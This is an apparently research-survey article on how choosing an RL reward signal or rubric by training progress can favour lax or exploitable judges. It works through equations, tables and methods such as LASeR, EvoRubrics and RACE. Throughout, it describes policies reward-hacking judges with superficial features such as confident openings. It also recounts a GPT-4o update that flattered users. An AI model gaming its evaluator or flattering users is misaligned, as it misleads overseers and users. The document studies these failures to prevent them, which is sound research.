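# Risks of choosing the reward signal according to how fast training improves

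## What it means to choose a reward by training progress

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the models have learned to predict text. For much of what people ask of a language model, such as medical advice or a summary of a research field, no exact scorer exists, so developers build imperfect ones and have to choose among them. One way to choose is to start training with each and keep the one under which training improves fastest. This rules out scorers from which the model learns nothing, but it can also favor a scorer that gives high scores too easily, because the scores can then rise quickly even if the outputs don't get much better.

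### Policies and evaluators

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a rule that gives every possible output a probability for each prompt. The evaluator is whatever scores the policy's outputs during training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop. The policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts, the evaluator gives each output a number, and the algorithm shifts the model's parameters in the direction that makes an output more likely, by an amount proportional to how good the output was. A negative amount makes the output less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated policy, often for thousands of batches.

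Evaluators come in several forms. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. A judge model is a general language model instructed to grade. Developers often give it a rubric, which is a list of weighted written criteria. The score is then the weight of the criteria that the judge marks as met, divided by the total weight. If three criteria weigh 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last scores 0.7. For mathematics and code, the evaluator can be a program that compares final answers or runs tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write all of these as one function of prompt and output because they share the weakness of being simplified stand-ins for what the developer wants.

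The proxy reward is the score from the evaluator used in training. To check whether it is meaningful, researchers compare it with a reference reward, a score from a more trusted source that is not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained policies against a single judge model, then regraded the same answers on the same rubrics with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. Only the judges differ, so any gap between the two scores comes from the training judge. The panel agrees with human medical and science graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so a reference reward approximates true quality but is not identical to it.

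### The group-normalised advantage

A raw score of 0.6 tells the algorithm little, because 0.6 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Most algorithms therefore convert scores into advantages, which measure how much better an output is than the policy's usual output for that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced a simple way to do this that is now in wide use. The algorithm samples a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in that paper), scores them all, and computes for each output i

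Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the output's score, m is the average score of the group and s is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores differ. Four outputs are enough to see what follows. Suppose the first two are bad answers and the last two are good ones.

| Evaluator | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Adds 0.3 to every output | 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
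| Gives every output 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Adds 0.6 to the second output only | 0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | −1.61, +1.15, +0.23, +0.23 |

The evaluator that adds 0.3 to every score produces exactly the same training as the accurate one, because the bonus also raises the average by 0.3, and subtracting the average removes it. Lambert shows more generally that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected update unchanged. The probabilities of all outputs must add up to one, so raising every output's score by the same amount has no net effect on that update.

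The third evaluator is also generous, but it gives every output in the group the same score, so the numerators are all zero and the policy learns nothing. The standard deviation is zero too, which is why programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty evaluators, note that such tied groups are common even when the evaluator makes no mistakes, for instance when the outputs are all right or all wrong. The computation used on these groups is wasted. This is why people want evaluators with high reward variance, meaning that their scores differ widely across outputs that the current policy is likely to produce.

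How much the width of the spread matters depends on the algorithm. With division by the standard deviation, scores of 0.38, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.42 also give advantages of −1 and +1, but any small random variation in the scores is amplified too. In variants that omit the division, the same scores give advantages of only ±0.02, compared with ±0.2 for the accurate evaluator in the table, and learning is proportionally slower.

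The last row shows the dangerous case, in which a bonus for one bad answer makes it the answer the algorithm reinforces most. Perhaps the answer opens with a confident phrase that the judge model scores as substance. Generous scoring therefore does harm when it is selective. A pass/fail evaluator cannot add a constant to every score, but random errors have a similar effect. If it wrongly passes a random share p of the bad outputs and wrongly fails a random share q of the good ones, the expected difference in reward between a good and a bad output shrinks from 1 to 1 − p − q. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the difference is 0.6, so the signal is weaker but still favors good outputs. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable errors, which are wrong passes that the policy can learn to trigger, can stall it or make it collapse.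 Mahmoud and colleagues measured overall false-positive rates of 4 to 37 percent for judges on medical rubrics, but such rates do not show how many of the errors are exploitable.

### The selection rule

Suppose a developer has K candidate evaluators and one starting policy. For each candidate Eₖ, the developer trains a copy of the starting policy for a fixed number of steps and computes from that run a single number Sₖ, the progress statistic. The selection rule is then

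choose the k for which Sₖ is largest.

The developer cares about a different number, Gₖ, which is the average reference reward of the policy trained against Eₖ minus that of the starting policy. The rule's shortfall is the largest Gₖ among the candidates minus the Gₖ of the one chosen. Even if Sₖ is a crude statistic, the shortfall is zero when the same candidate ranks first on both Sₖ and Gₖ.

A person who compares four training curves and keeps the reward with the steepest one follows this rule. So does an automatic procedure such as LASeR, which picks among reward models during training. Revising an evaluator also fits, with the current rubric and its edited versions as the candidates, though the developer may continue training the current policy instead of starting over. Much depends on what Sₖ measures, and there are three kinds of statistic to distinguish.

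The most readily available measure is the rise in the evaluator's own score, which is the average that Eₖ gives the trained policy minus the average it gave the starting policy. A constant bonus drops out of this too. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to tell bias from exploitation, since a judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve up or down and cannot make two curves diverge. The rise does depend on the evaluator's units. Multiplying its scores by ten makes the rise ten times as large, even though group-normalised training yields essentially the same policy. Reward models have no natural zero or unit, so comparing their raw rises means very little. Rubric scores all run from 0 to 1, which makes them easier to compare, but their rise still includes whatever the policy gained from the judge's mistakes. In a medical training run by Yang and colleagues, the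 training judge's score on a separate set of test questions climbed to 72 percent, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then fell. A developer who looked only at the first curve would have counted the remaining 360 steps as progress.

A developer can also choose a reward by a training-side quantity, such as the training loss, the reward variance or the share of tied groups. These describe how smoothly the algorithm runs and how much signal it receives, but do not depend on whether the scores are right. In the table above, the accurate evaluator has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the one that favours a bad answer has 0.22, so a rule that picked the wider spread would pick the wrong evaluator. POW3R uses a similar approach, giving more weight to the rubric criteria on which a group's outputs differ most. When Yang and colleagues tried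 that reweighting in their medical setting, the stronger judge scored the results lower than those from the original rubric, though one comparison does not settle whether variance is a bad guide in general.

Training progress can also mean improvement on an independent task measure, a test that plays no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of medical questions with its own rubrics, to compare policies trained against a weak and a strong judge. The weak judge's policy peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The strong judge's policy reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end. A selection rule based on HealthBench would have picked the strong judge. The judges' own scores did not reveal the weak judge's policy's decline, since the training judge's score peaked at or very near the last checkpoint in all four main runs, with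 either judge.

However, independence is a matter of degree. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, one for training a model and the other for monitoring it, and share many faults. If the monitoring measure is also a judge model, it may have the same blind spots as the training judge. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that the errors of nine leading judge models overlap so much that the nine models together amount to about two independent votes.

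A measure can also be independent and still miss the thing that goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed almost anything they told it. According to Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main signals during training. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trial comparisons preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt off", but no test in the release process tracked flattery. As far as this account goes, OpenAI had not run a contest between evaluators, but it had accepted a change of evaluator because the measurements it was watching looked healthy. That is the same inference as in a contest, with two candidates, the old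 reward and the new.

### Over-optimisation and the second search

Training can go too far even with a single fixed evaluator. In reward over-optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality first improves and then stalls or declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the small ones. The large model's score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under reinforcement learning, the curve fitted d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have shifted. α sets the early gain,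 and β sets how early and how steeply the score declines. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy does score higher on new prompts, but on a measure that no longer tracks the goal.

In that experiment, the reward model stays fixed while the policy searches for outputs that this model scores highly, including those it overrates by mistake. Choosing the evaluator by training progress adds a second search, over evaluators. This favours evaluators whose scores the policy can raise quickly, and an exploitable error is one thing that makes scores easy to raise. The usual restraint on over-optimisation, a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, limits the first search but not the number of evaluators a developer tries.

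Short trial runs may make matters worse. Gao and colleagues were able to fit reward models of every size with the same α, varying only β. On their fitted curves, good and poor reward models differ mainly late in training, so a developer who compared them early would have little evidence to tell them apart, even with access to the reference reward. The formula breaks down very close to the starting point, so this suggests caution about short trials but doesn't prove that they fail.

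Later theory connects the two searches. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training against a learned reward as picking the best of many candidates using noisy information. In their model, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, further optimisation fits the noise. They trace part of this result to work on adaptive data analysis, which studies choices that depend on results already seen. Picking an evaluator after seeing how training against it goes is one such choice.

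Given a set of candidate evaluators, a starting policy and a progress statistic, when does the candidate with the highest Sₖ have a lower reference gain Gₖ than another candidate the developer could have chosen? In particular, when does the rule rank a lax judge, which often credits outputs that do not deserve it, above an accurate one? Which changes to the statistic or the rule reduce the shortfall in Gₖ, and what are their drawbacks?

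## Training methods that choose or revise their own reward

Several published methods apply a selection rule automatically while the policy trains. Some switch among existing reward models, and others rewrite a rubric. They measure progress with statistics ranging from the training loss to task performance, and only some of these statistics depend on the quality of the policy's outputs.

### Choosing a reward model by the training loss

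A reward model that grades essays well may grade mathematics badly, and developers often can't tell in advance which one suits a task. Running several at once takes a lot of computation, and their scores often conflict. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses one reward model per batch of prompts and treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem of choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. Each round of the method has five steps.

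1. The current policy turns the 16 prompts of a batch into vectors, and the average of these vectors, c, describes the batch.
2. A bandit algorithm called LinUCB picks the reward model k with the largest value of cᵀθₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c).
3. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt. The chosen reward model scores them, and the program draws ten pairs per prompt, each with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response.
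4. The policy trains on these pairs.
5. The program computes the training loss on the batch. The negative of this loss, after normalisation, is the payoff with which LinUCB updates its estimates for that reward model.

In step 2, cᵀθₖ predicts reward model k's payoff on a batch like this one from its earlier payoffs. The square root is a bonus for reward models that have rarely been used on similar batches, so that the algorithm keeps trying them, and α sets the size of the bonus.

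LASeR trains on pairs and does not use the group-normalised advantages described earlier. For a pair with preferred response w and rejected response l, the loss is

−log σ(z), where z = β(log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − log[π(l)/π₀(l)]).

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy at the end of the previous iteration, β is a fixed scale, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The scaled margin z measures how much more the policy has moved from π₀ towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one. The loss is 0.693 at z = 0, where σ(z) = 0.5, and 0.127 at z = 2, where σ(z) = 0.881. Before normalisation, the payoff therefore rises from −0.693 to −0.127 as the policy learns to follow the reward model's ordering.

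Nguyen and colleagues interpret a low loss as a sign that the reward model ranks responses informatively and consistently. This makes sense for random errors, because contradictory rankings pull the policy in different directions and keep the loss high. But a reward model can also be consistently wrong. Suppose one reward model always prefers the longer response and another prefers the correct one. The policy can learn to write more after a few updates because length differs in the same simple way in every pair, whereas being correct takes something different for each problem. The margin would then grow faster under the reward model that prefers length, so LinUCB would choose it more often. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding.

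The loss does not measure whether a reward model has ordered the pairs correctly. At the start of an iteration π and π₀ are identical, so every pair has a loss of 0.693 no matter which reward model ordered it. Reversing all of a reward model's preferences would swap the labels in each pair but leave the starting loss unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues found that their starting model already gave slightly higher probability to the better response in most pairs of a labelled benchmark. Correct orderings may therefore be somewhat easier to learn than reversed ones, which would slightly reduce the risk.

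For reasoning tasks, the loss has a second part, the average negative log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the preferred response. This part is 0.105 if the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, and 0.357 if the probability is 0.7. Raising z from 0 to about 0.6 lowers the loss by as much as the difference between these two values. A reward model that gives higher scores to responses the policy was already likely to write can therefore get a better payoff without the policy learning anything, though this too is an inference.

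Nguyen and colleagues report good results. They trained Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, and averaged its accuracy on tests of commonsense reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge.

| How the reward model is chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| LASeR | 76.32 |
| All four, keeping pairs on which they agree most | 75.41 |
| Each in turn | 74.95 |
| Best single reward model on a public benchmark | 74.87 |
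| At random for each batch | 74.74 |
| By a classifier trained on labelled preferences | 74.60 |
| Average over the four used singly | 73.62 |

These tests have known answers, which played no part in choosing the reward model. A development set did determine when to stop each run, and LASeR needed 10 iterations, compared with 25 for random choice. The classifier learned from labelled preferences which reward model to use for each prompt, but it still did worse than choosing by training loss. On ordinary chat prompts, a GPT-4o judge preferred the LASeR policy to the policy from the best single reward model in 56 percent of comparisons.

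However, the four candidates were all strong performers on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled preferences, so independent information about their quality was available before the bandit made its first choice. A poor choice also did little harm, since the average reward model was only 1.25 points behind the best. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a good pool, and warn that performance may degrade if the pool contains only weak or biased models. They add that the method does not explicitly address safety or bias in the selection. Their results support using the loss to choose among competent reward models, but give little indication of what happens when one candidate is too lenient.

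### Judging every candidate by the task itself

In robot simulation, programmers can often write down the task reward exactly, such as how fast a simulated humanoid runs. This reward alone may give too little guidance for learning, so they add shaping rewards for helpful behaviour, such as staying upright. People usually choose among shaping rewards by trial and error, and *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) automates that choice. Its algorithm starts with K candidate rewards, each with its own policy. At each step it picks one candidate, trains that candidate's policy for a while, and measures the policy's performance under the task reward. It uses the result to update the estimates that guide the next pick, and at the end it returns the policy with the highest task reward.

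ORSO resembles LASeR in shifting training towards promising candidates during the run, but its progress statistic is the quantity the programmers care about. In the notation of the selection rule, Sₖ equals Gₖ plus a constant, as long as the task reward captures the goal. Being easy to satisfy therefore gives a shaping reward no advantage in selection unless the robot also gets better at the task. ORSO also trains a separate policy for each shaping reward, which makes it clearer which reward led to an improvement. In LASeR all the reward models train the same policy, so the results of one can depend on what the policy learned under another.

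ORSO can still favor the wrong reward by judging candidates too early. Zhang and colleagues warn that early performance "may be misleading" and give the example of a reward that leads at first and then levels off. Their mathematical guarantee limits each candidate's regret, which is the gap between the best achievable task reward and the candidate's own, added up over training. To derive this guarantee, they assume that one candidate always has at least as much cumulative task reward as any other candidate trained for the same number of steps, and that its average task reward keeps rising.

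In an invented example, candidate A earns task rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 over four rounds, while candidate B earns 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. After three rounds A still leads on cumulative reward, by 1.1 to 1.0, although B's final reward is twice as high. The guarantee does not apply here because neither candidate is ahead in every round. The practical remedy is to keep exploring other candidates. Zhang and colleagues note that a rule that mostly trains the current leader does well when early results predict later ones, but otherwise risks committing to the wrong candidate. More exploratory rules reduce this risk but use more training on poor candidates.

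Within a fixed training budget, ORSO found rewards that performed 56 percent better on average than those from methods such as EUREKA, which trains a policy on every candidate reward. But ORSO needs a task reward to measure. Without one, many developers use rubrics and then have to decide when to change them.

### The case against fixed rubrics

In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a rubric written before training cannot suit the policy for long. Early on it may be so strict that every answer scores low. As the policy improves, more answers meet all the criteria, and the saturated rubric stops distinguishing excellent answers from adequate ones. In both cases the answers in a group get nearly equal scores. They add that saturation also encourages reward hacking, in which the policy finds superficial ways to meet the criteria.

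*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often all the answers in a group received the same score, based on groups of answers to 100 fixed prompts sampled at five points in a training run. The share of such groups was 32 percent at step 200, between 27 and 29 percent from step 400 to step 800, and 44 percent at step 1,000. Average performance on separate tests barely changed between steps 500 and 1,000, from 60.8 to 61.0. The run followed EvoLM, an earlier method that alternates on a set schedule between training the policy and training the model that writes the rubrics. Regular retraining therefore did not prevent ties in this run, but the figures are only indirect evidence about rubrics that never change.

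More direct evidence comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who developed a training system called HarnessRL. For comparison, they trained a policy with fixed rubrics and checked how the training reward ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt. They compared these rankings with those of a stronger model, which did not see the rubrics and agreed with two human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. By the end of training, the reward gave equal scores to 27.6 percent of the pairs, ranked 38.4 percent in the same order as the stronger model, and ranked 19.8 percent in the opposite order. In the remaining 14.2 percent, it scored one answer higher when the stronger model ranked the two as equal.

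Fixed rubrics leave many answers tied, but a larger share of pairs had score differences that did not reflect differences in quality. A method that only detects ties will miss these pairs. When Wang and colleagues compared twelve variants of training, the share of correctly ordered pairs had a rank correlation of 0.92 with scores on unfamiliar tests. The correlation was 0.74 for having few pairs tied at high scores and about zero for having few tied at low scores.

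Tied scores can also have several causes. The answers may be nearly identical, they may differ but be equally good, or the evaluator may be so lenient that it credits them all. In training runs with their own method, Chen and colleagues found that in 95.5 percent of the tied groups, every answer scored 0.8 or more. They conclude that the criteria have become too easy for the policy. But a lenient judge would produce the same pattern. Their training judge was a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and they did not have a stronger model regrade the answers.

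Still, watching the training signal has some value, because an evaluator that ranks answers accurately can be a poor source of reward. Chen and colleagues compared their trained rubrics with a conventional reward model on RewardBench 2, which tests how well evaluators pick the better answer. The reward model scored 86.4 and the rubrics scored 49.2. Yet the policy trained on the reward model averaged 63.5 on eight separate tests, the lowest of all the methods compared, while the policy trained with the rubrics averaged 73.0. Choosing an evaluator by benchmark accuracy alone would therefore have produced the worst policy. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers may not carry over to the answers a policy produces during training.

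### Keeping the criteria that separate answers

One response is to add criteria during training and keep those on which the current answers differ. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a model that searches the web and writes long research reports with citations. Before training, a language model searches for material on each question and writes an initial set of criteria, which stay in use throughout. At each training step, the language model reads the policy's latest answers, with the search results behind them, and writes new criteria. These reward strengths that the existing criteria miss or penalise bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look precise.

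To keep the list short, the program scores every answer in the group on each added criterion. It deletes criteria on which all the answers score the same, then keeps a fixed number of those with the highest standard deviation. The progress statistic for a criterion is therefore the spread of its scores, a form of reward variance. The search results give the language model independent information when it writes the criteria, but the program uses none when it decides which to keep.

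Suppose seven of eight answers mention a dangerous drug interaction and four of the eight open with a summary. If the judge scores each criterion as 0 or 1, the standard deviations are 0.33 and 0.50, so the summary criterion ranks higher even though it matters less. The rule favours criteria that about half the answers meet, whether or not those answers are better. It also deletes any criterion that every answer fails. If all the answers in a group copied their sources, a criterion against copying would have zero spread, and the rule would delete it when it was most needed. The method has some protection against this, because the language model could write the criterion again at the next step and the initial criteria are exempt from deletion. These examples follow from the rule as described, not from observed training runs.

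Evidence suggests that evolving rubrics help, but it does not isolate the effect of the retention rule. Shao and colleagues compared training with and without the added criteria, and found that leaving them out lowered the average score across three benchmarks by up to 2 points, with the gap widening over time. The benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or checked, and these did not influence which criteria the program kept. But the comparison removes all the new criteria, so the benefit may come from what the language model wrote rather than from keeping the criteria with the widest spread.

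Shao and colleagues also report that a higher reward in training did not necessarily mean higher benchmark scores, and that some benchmark scores that looked flat at first improved with longer training. A developer who stopped early would therefore have underrated the reward in use. Both observations are relevant to progress statistics in general.

### Training the model that writes the rubrics

EvoRubrics goes further and trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. Both are versions of the same language model, with separate sets of small add-on weights. At every training step, the policy writes several answers to a question and the rubric writer produces several rubrics for it. A judge model scores each answer under each rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics, and a rubric's reward is the weighted sum of four measures, with equal weights:

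- how widely its scores differ across the answers (their standard deviation);
- how different its criteria are from one another;
- how similar the judge considers it to a reference rubric prepared in advance;
- how much the answers improve under the reference rubric when the policy revises them with the new rubric as guidance.

Ding and colleagues call the scheme adversarial. The policy gets more reward by meeting the rubric's criteria. As more answers meet them, the scores bunch together, and the rubric writer's reward falls until the writer finds criteria that some answers fail. The reference rubric is the independent check, because a rubric that separates answers by an irrelevant feature can score well on spread but should score poorly on similarity to the reference and on improvement measured by the reference.

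Ding and colleagues also tested a self-supervised version without the reference rubric. It drops the similarity measure and credits each rubric with the improvement in scores under that rubric. This comes close to choosing an evaluator by how much its own score rises, except that the rise comes from one round of revision instead of training. A rubric that asks for a closing summary could earn full credit, since the policy can add a summary to any answer, while one that asks for the correct dose of a drug earns nothing if the policy does not know the dose. They trained on medical questions, starting from the model Qwen3-4B, and tested the policies on four benchmarks.

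| Policy | HealthBench Hard (%) | RaR-Medicine (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | FollowBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| After imitating a stronger model, before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Trained on fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics with reference rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics, self-supervised | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

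The self-supervised version did nearly as well as the full one on HealthBench Hard, which comes from the same collection as the training questions. On the other three benchmarks, which test unfamiliar medical questions, conversation and instruction following, it scored below both the original model and its own starting point. Someone who looked only at HealthBench Hard would have concluded that the reference rubrics hardly mattered.

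This is consistent with the worry about rubrics that reward easy gains, but does not confirm it. Training on the fixed reference rubrics caused similar declines, so the cause may be narrow medical training. Two parts of the rubric's reward changed at once, and each experiment ran only once. The same model also served as judge in training and testing, so some of the HealthBench gains may come from what the policies learned about that judge. Ding and colleagues warn that a jointly trained policy and evaluator may amplify shared biases, and that the evaluator may drift towards overly narrow criteria.

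### Rubrics that inherit an old ordering

RACE, a method by Chen and colleagues, uses scores to decide when to retrain the rubric writer. A single model, Qwen3-8B, acts as policy and rubric writer in alternating phases, and a smaller frozen model judges throughout. During a policy phase, a group of answers counts as saturated if its scores have a high average and a standard deviation of at most 0.06. Training switches to the rubric writer when a running average of the share of saturated groups reaches a threshold, initially 40 percent. It switches back when the rubric writer's own reward levels off, meaning that its average over the latest five steps exceeds its average over the previous five by no more than a second threshold, initially 0.005. The program adjusts both thresholds during training to keep the phases near a target length.

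RACE tries to determine why the scores in a group are so close. If the answers are similar in wording and meaning, it sets the group aside. If the answers differ but their scores don't, it treats the rubric as the cause and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a training example for the rubric writer. This doesn't account for answers that differ but are equally good. A new rubric can separate such answers only by something other than quality.

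The stored pair keeps the order that the old rubric gave it. Let m_old be the old difference in score between the two answers, and m the difference under a new rubric, measured in the same direction. The new rubric's reward is

m / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1.

If the old rubric gave the two answers 0.90 and 0.88, a new rubric gets the full reward of 1 for widening the gap from 0.02 to 0.05. If the old gap was 0.10, the new rubric gets 1 for matching it and 0.5 for a gap half as large. A new rubric that reverses the order gets a negative reward, even if the old order was wrong. If the two old scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, and the rubric writer learns to prefer that answer.

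The rubric writer therefore depends on the old rubric's ordering in the groups where that ordering is least informative. Some of these orderings will be right, such as when seven good answers tie and one bad answer scores lower. But in the fixed-rubric run that Wang and colleagues examined, the worse answer got the higher reward in about 27 percent of the pairs with different rewards. That run used different models and rubrics, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how often an inherited ordering may be wrong.

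RACE nevertheless did well on tests that played no part in its choices. Its policy beat EvoLM's on all eight benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and code, averaging 73.0 against 71.3. Its rubrics also picked the better answer more often than EvoLM's on RewardBench 2, by 49.2 to 46.0, and still led when a much stronger judge applied them. This is evidence against the idea that RACE merely entrenches old mistakes. One reason for the improvement may be that its criteria became more specific. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the EvoLM rubric required the correct maximum area, while the RACE rubric gave the figure, 144 square units. Here the rubric writer's knowledge of mathematics added information that the old ordering lacked. However, the eight benchmarks all have definite answers, so they don't measure how the method affects open-ended advice and writing, where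 developers most need rubrics.

In HarnessRL, Wang and colleagues argue that a rise in reward cannot validate a change to the rubric, because the change itself affects the score. When their system suspects that a criterion rewards something superficial, it rewrites the rubric and regrades the same answers. It accepts the change only if the average score falls by a set amount and the rewritten criteria still distinguish between the answers. In one example task, the reward fell from 100 to 32.8 over 130 training steps while quality, as measured by a stronger model, rose from 58.1 to 61.0. A rule that required scores to rise would have rejected those rubric changes. But a fall in score does not prove that a change is right, since an unreasonably strict criterion also lowers scores. Human annotators judged that 82.5 percent of a sample of accepted changes addressed the fault the system had diagnosed.

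### Where independent information enters

Two other systems change their evaluators during a project without using the training signal to decide which ones to keep. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, which revises the instructions, tools and memory around a language model but not the model's weights. It ranks criteria partly by how well they distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, and accepts a revision only if it improves results on a separate set of validation tasks. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent selects or builds a scoring tool for each query by matching the task to descriptions of the tools, so the choice does not depend on training progress.

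| Method | Source | What determines the choice | Independent check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASeR | Nguyen and colleagues | Negative training loss after each batch | None in the choice itself; a labelled benchmark guided the selection of the pool |
| ORSO | Zhang and colleagues | Task reward earned by each candidate's policy | Yes, the task reward |
| DR Tulu | Shao and colleagues | Spread of each added criterion's scores | None in the ranking; search results inform the writing of criteria |
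| EvoRubrics | Ding and colleagues | Spread of scores, variety of criteria, similarity to a reference rubric and improvement under it | Yes, the reference rubric |
| EvoRubrics, self-supervised | Ding and colleagues | Spread of scores, variety of criteria and improvement under the same rubric | None |
| RACE | Chen and colleagues | Share of saturated groups, levelling-off of the rubric writer's reward, and score gaps in the old rubric's direction | None |
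| HarnessRL | Wang and colleagues | Diagnosis of a faulty criterion, then a fall in the score of the same answers | None in the choice; a stronger model measures quality for analysis only |
| RuHarness | Chen and colleagues | Link between criteria and task success, then the validation score | Yes, task outcomes and separate validation tasks |
| RLAR | Feng and colleagues | Match between the task and descriptions of scoring tools | None from training results; checks that each new tool works as described |

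## When measured progress ranks a lax judge first

LASeR, DR Tulu and RACE all choose or revise evaluators without an independent quality check in the choice itself. This does not necessarily lead to lax judges, because whether a selection rule favours laxity depends on the kind of mistakes a judge makes and on the progress statistic. A small invented model of score arithmetic is enough to work out the conditions, though it is not a theory of training. Gupta and Joshi list a theory of errors that a policy can exploit as the field's largest open problem.

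### Three judges scoring the same outputs

Suppose every output is either good or bad, and let p now be the share of the policy's outputs that are good. Some outputs also have a feature that is easy to produce and unrelated to quality, such as a confident opening phrase. Let q be the share of outputs with this feature, and suppose the feature is equally common among good and bad outputs. Three judges grade each output as pass or fail.

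- The strict judge passes only good outputs, so its average score is p.
- The random judge passes good outputs and a random share a of the bad ones, so its average score is p + a(1 − p).
- The exploitable judge passes good outputs and every bad output with the cheap feature, so its average score is p + (1 − p)q.

If a and q are equal, the random and exploitable judges have the same false-positive rate, so counting mistakes in an audit would not distinguish them. They differ once training begins because the policy can raise q but not a.

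Write p′ and q′ for the speeds at which p and q change. The strict judge's score rises at speed p′, and the exploitable judge's score rises at speed p′(1 − q) + q′(1 − p). The exploitable judge's score therefore rises faster when

q′(1 − p) > p′q.

The gap between the two scores is (1 − p)q, the share of all outputs that are bad but pass. The condition holds exactly when this share is growing. For example, if p rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and q rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the share grows from 0.07 to 0.325.

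| Judge | Score before | Score after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Random, passing 20 percent of bad outputs | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Exploitable | 0.37 | 0.675 | 0.305 |

Only 0.05 of the exploitable judge's rise is real improvement. The other 0.255 comes from wrongly passed outputs, which grow from 7 to 32.5 percent of all outputs. With the random judge, wrongly passed outputs fall from 14 to 13 percent, because there are fewer bad outputs left to pass by mistake. Random laxity makes progress look slightly smaller than it is, so a rule that picks the judge with the largest rise does not favour it.

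In this comparison all three judges score the same policy. A real selection rule trains a separate policy against each judge, which puts the random judge at a slightly greater disadvantage. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that when a judge makes random errors in group-normalised training with large groups, the average advantage of a good output exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ, where J is one minus the two error rates and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. At p = 0.30 this gives 2.18 for the strict judge and 1.61 for the random one, so the random judge's policy learns about a quarter more slowly. By the time the strict judge's policy has gained 0.05, the random judge's policy has gained a little under 0.04, and the random judge's own score has risen by about 0.03.

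In their equations, training with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training without errors. At J = 0 the policy stops improving, and a negative J drives it towards bad outputs. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a small model to write Python code and flipped test results at random. The exploitable judge never rejects a good output, so its J is 1 − q. In the example, its J starts at 0.9, better than the random judge's 0.8, and falls to 0.5. If every output eventually had the feature, J would be zero and the policy would stop learning the task.

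The policy trained against the exploitable judge may not improve. If p stays at 0.30 while q reaches 0.50, the judge's score still rises by 0.28. Even if every output became bad, the score would rise from 0.37 to 0.50, a gain of 0.13 compared with 0.05 for the strict judge. The rule would then select a judge with a reference gain of −0.30 over one with a reference gain of 0.05.

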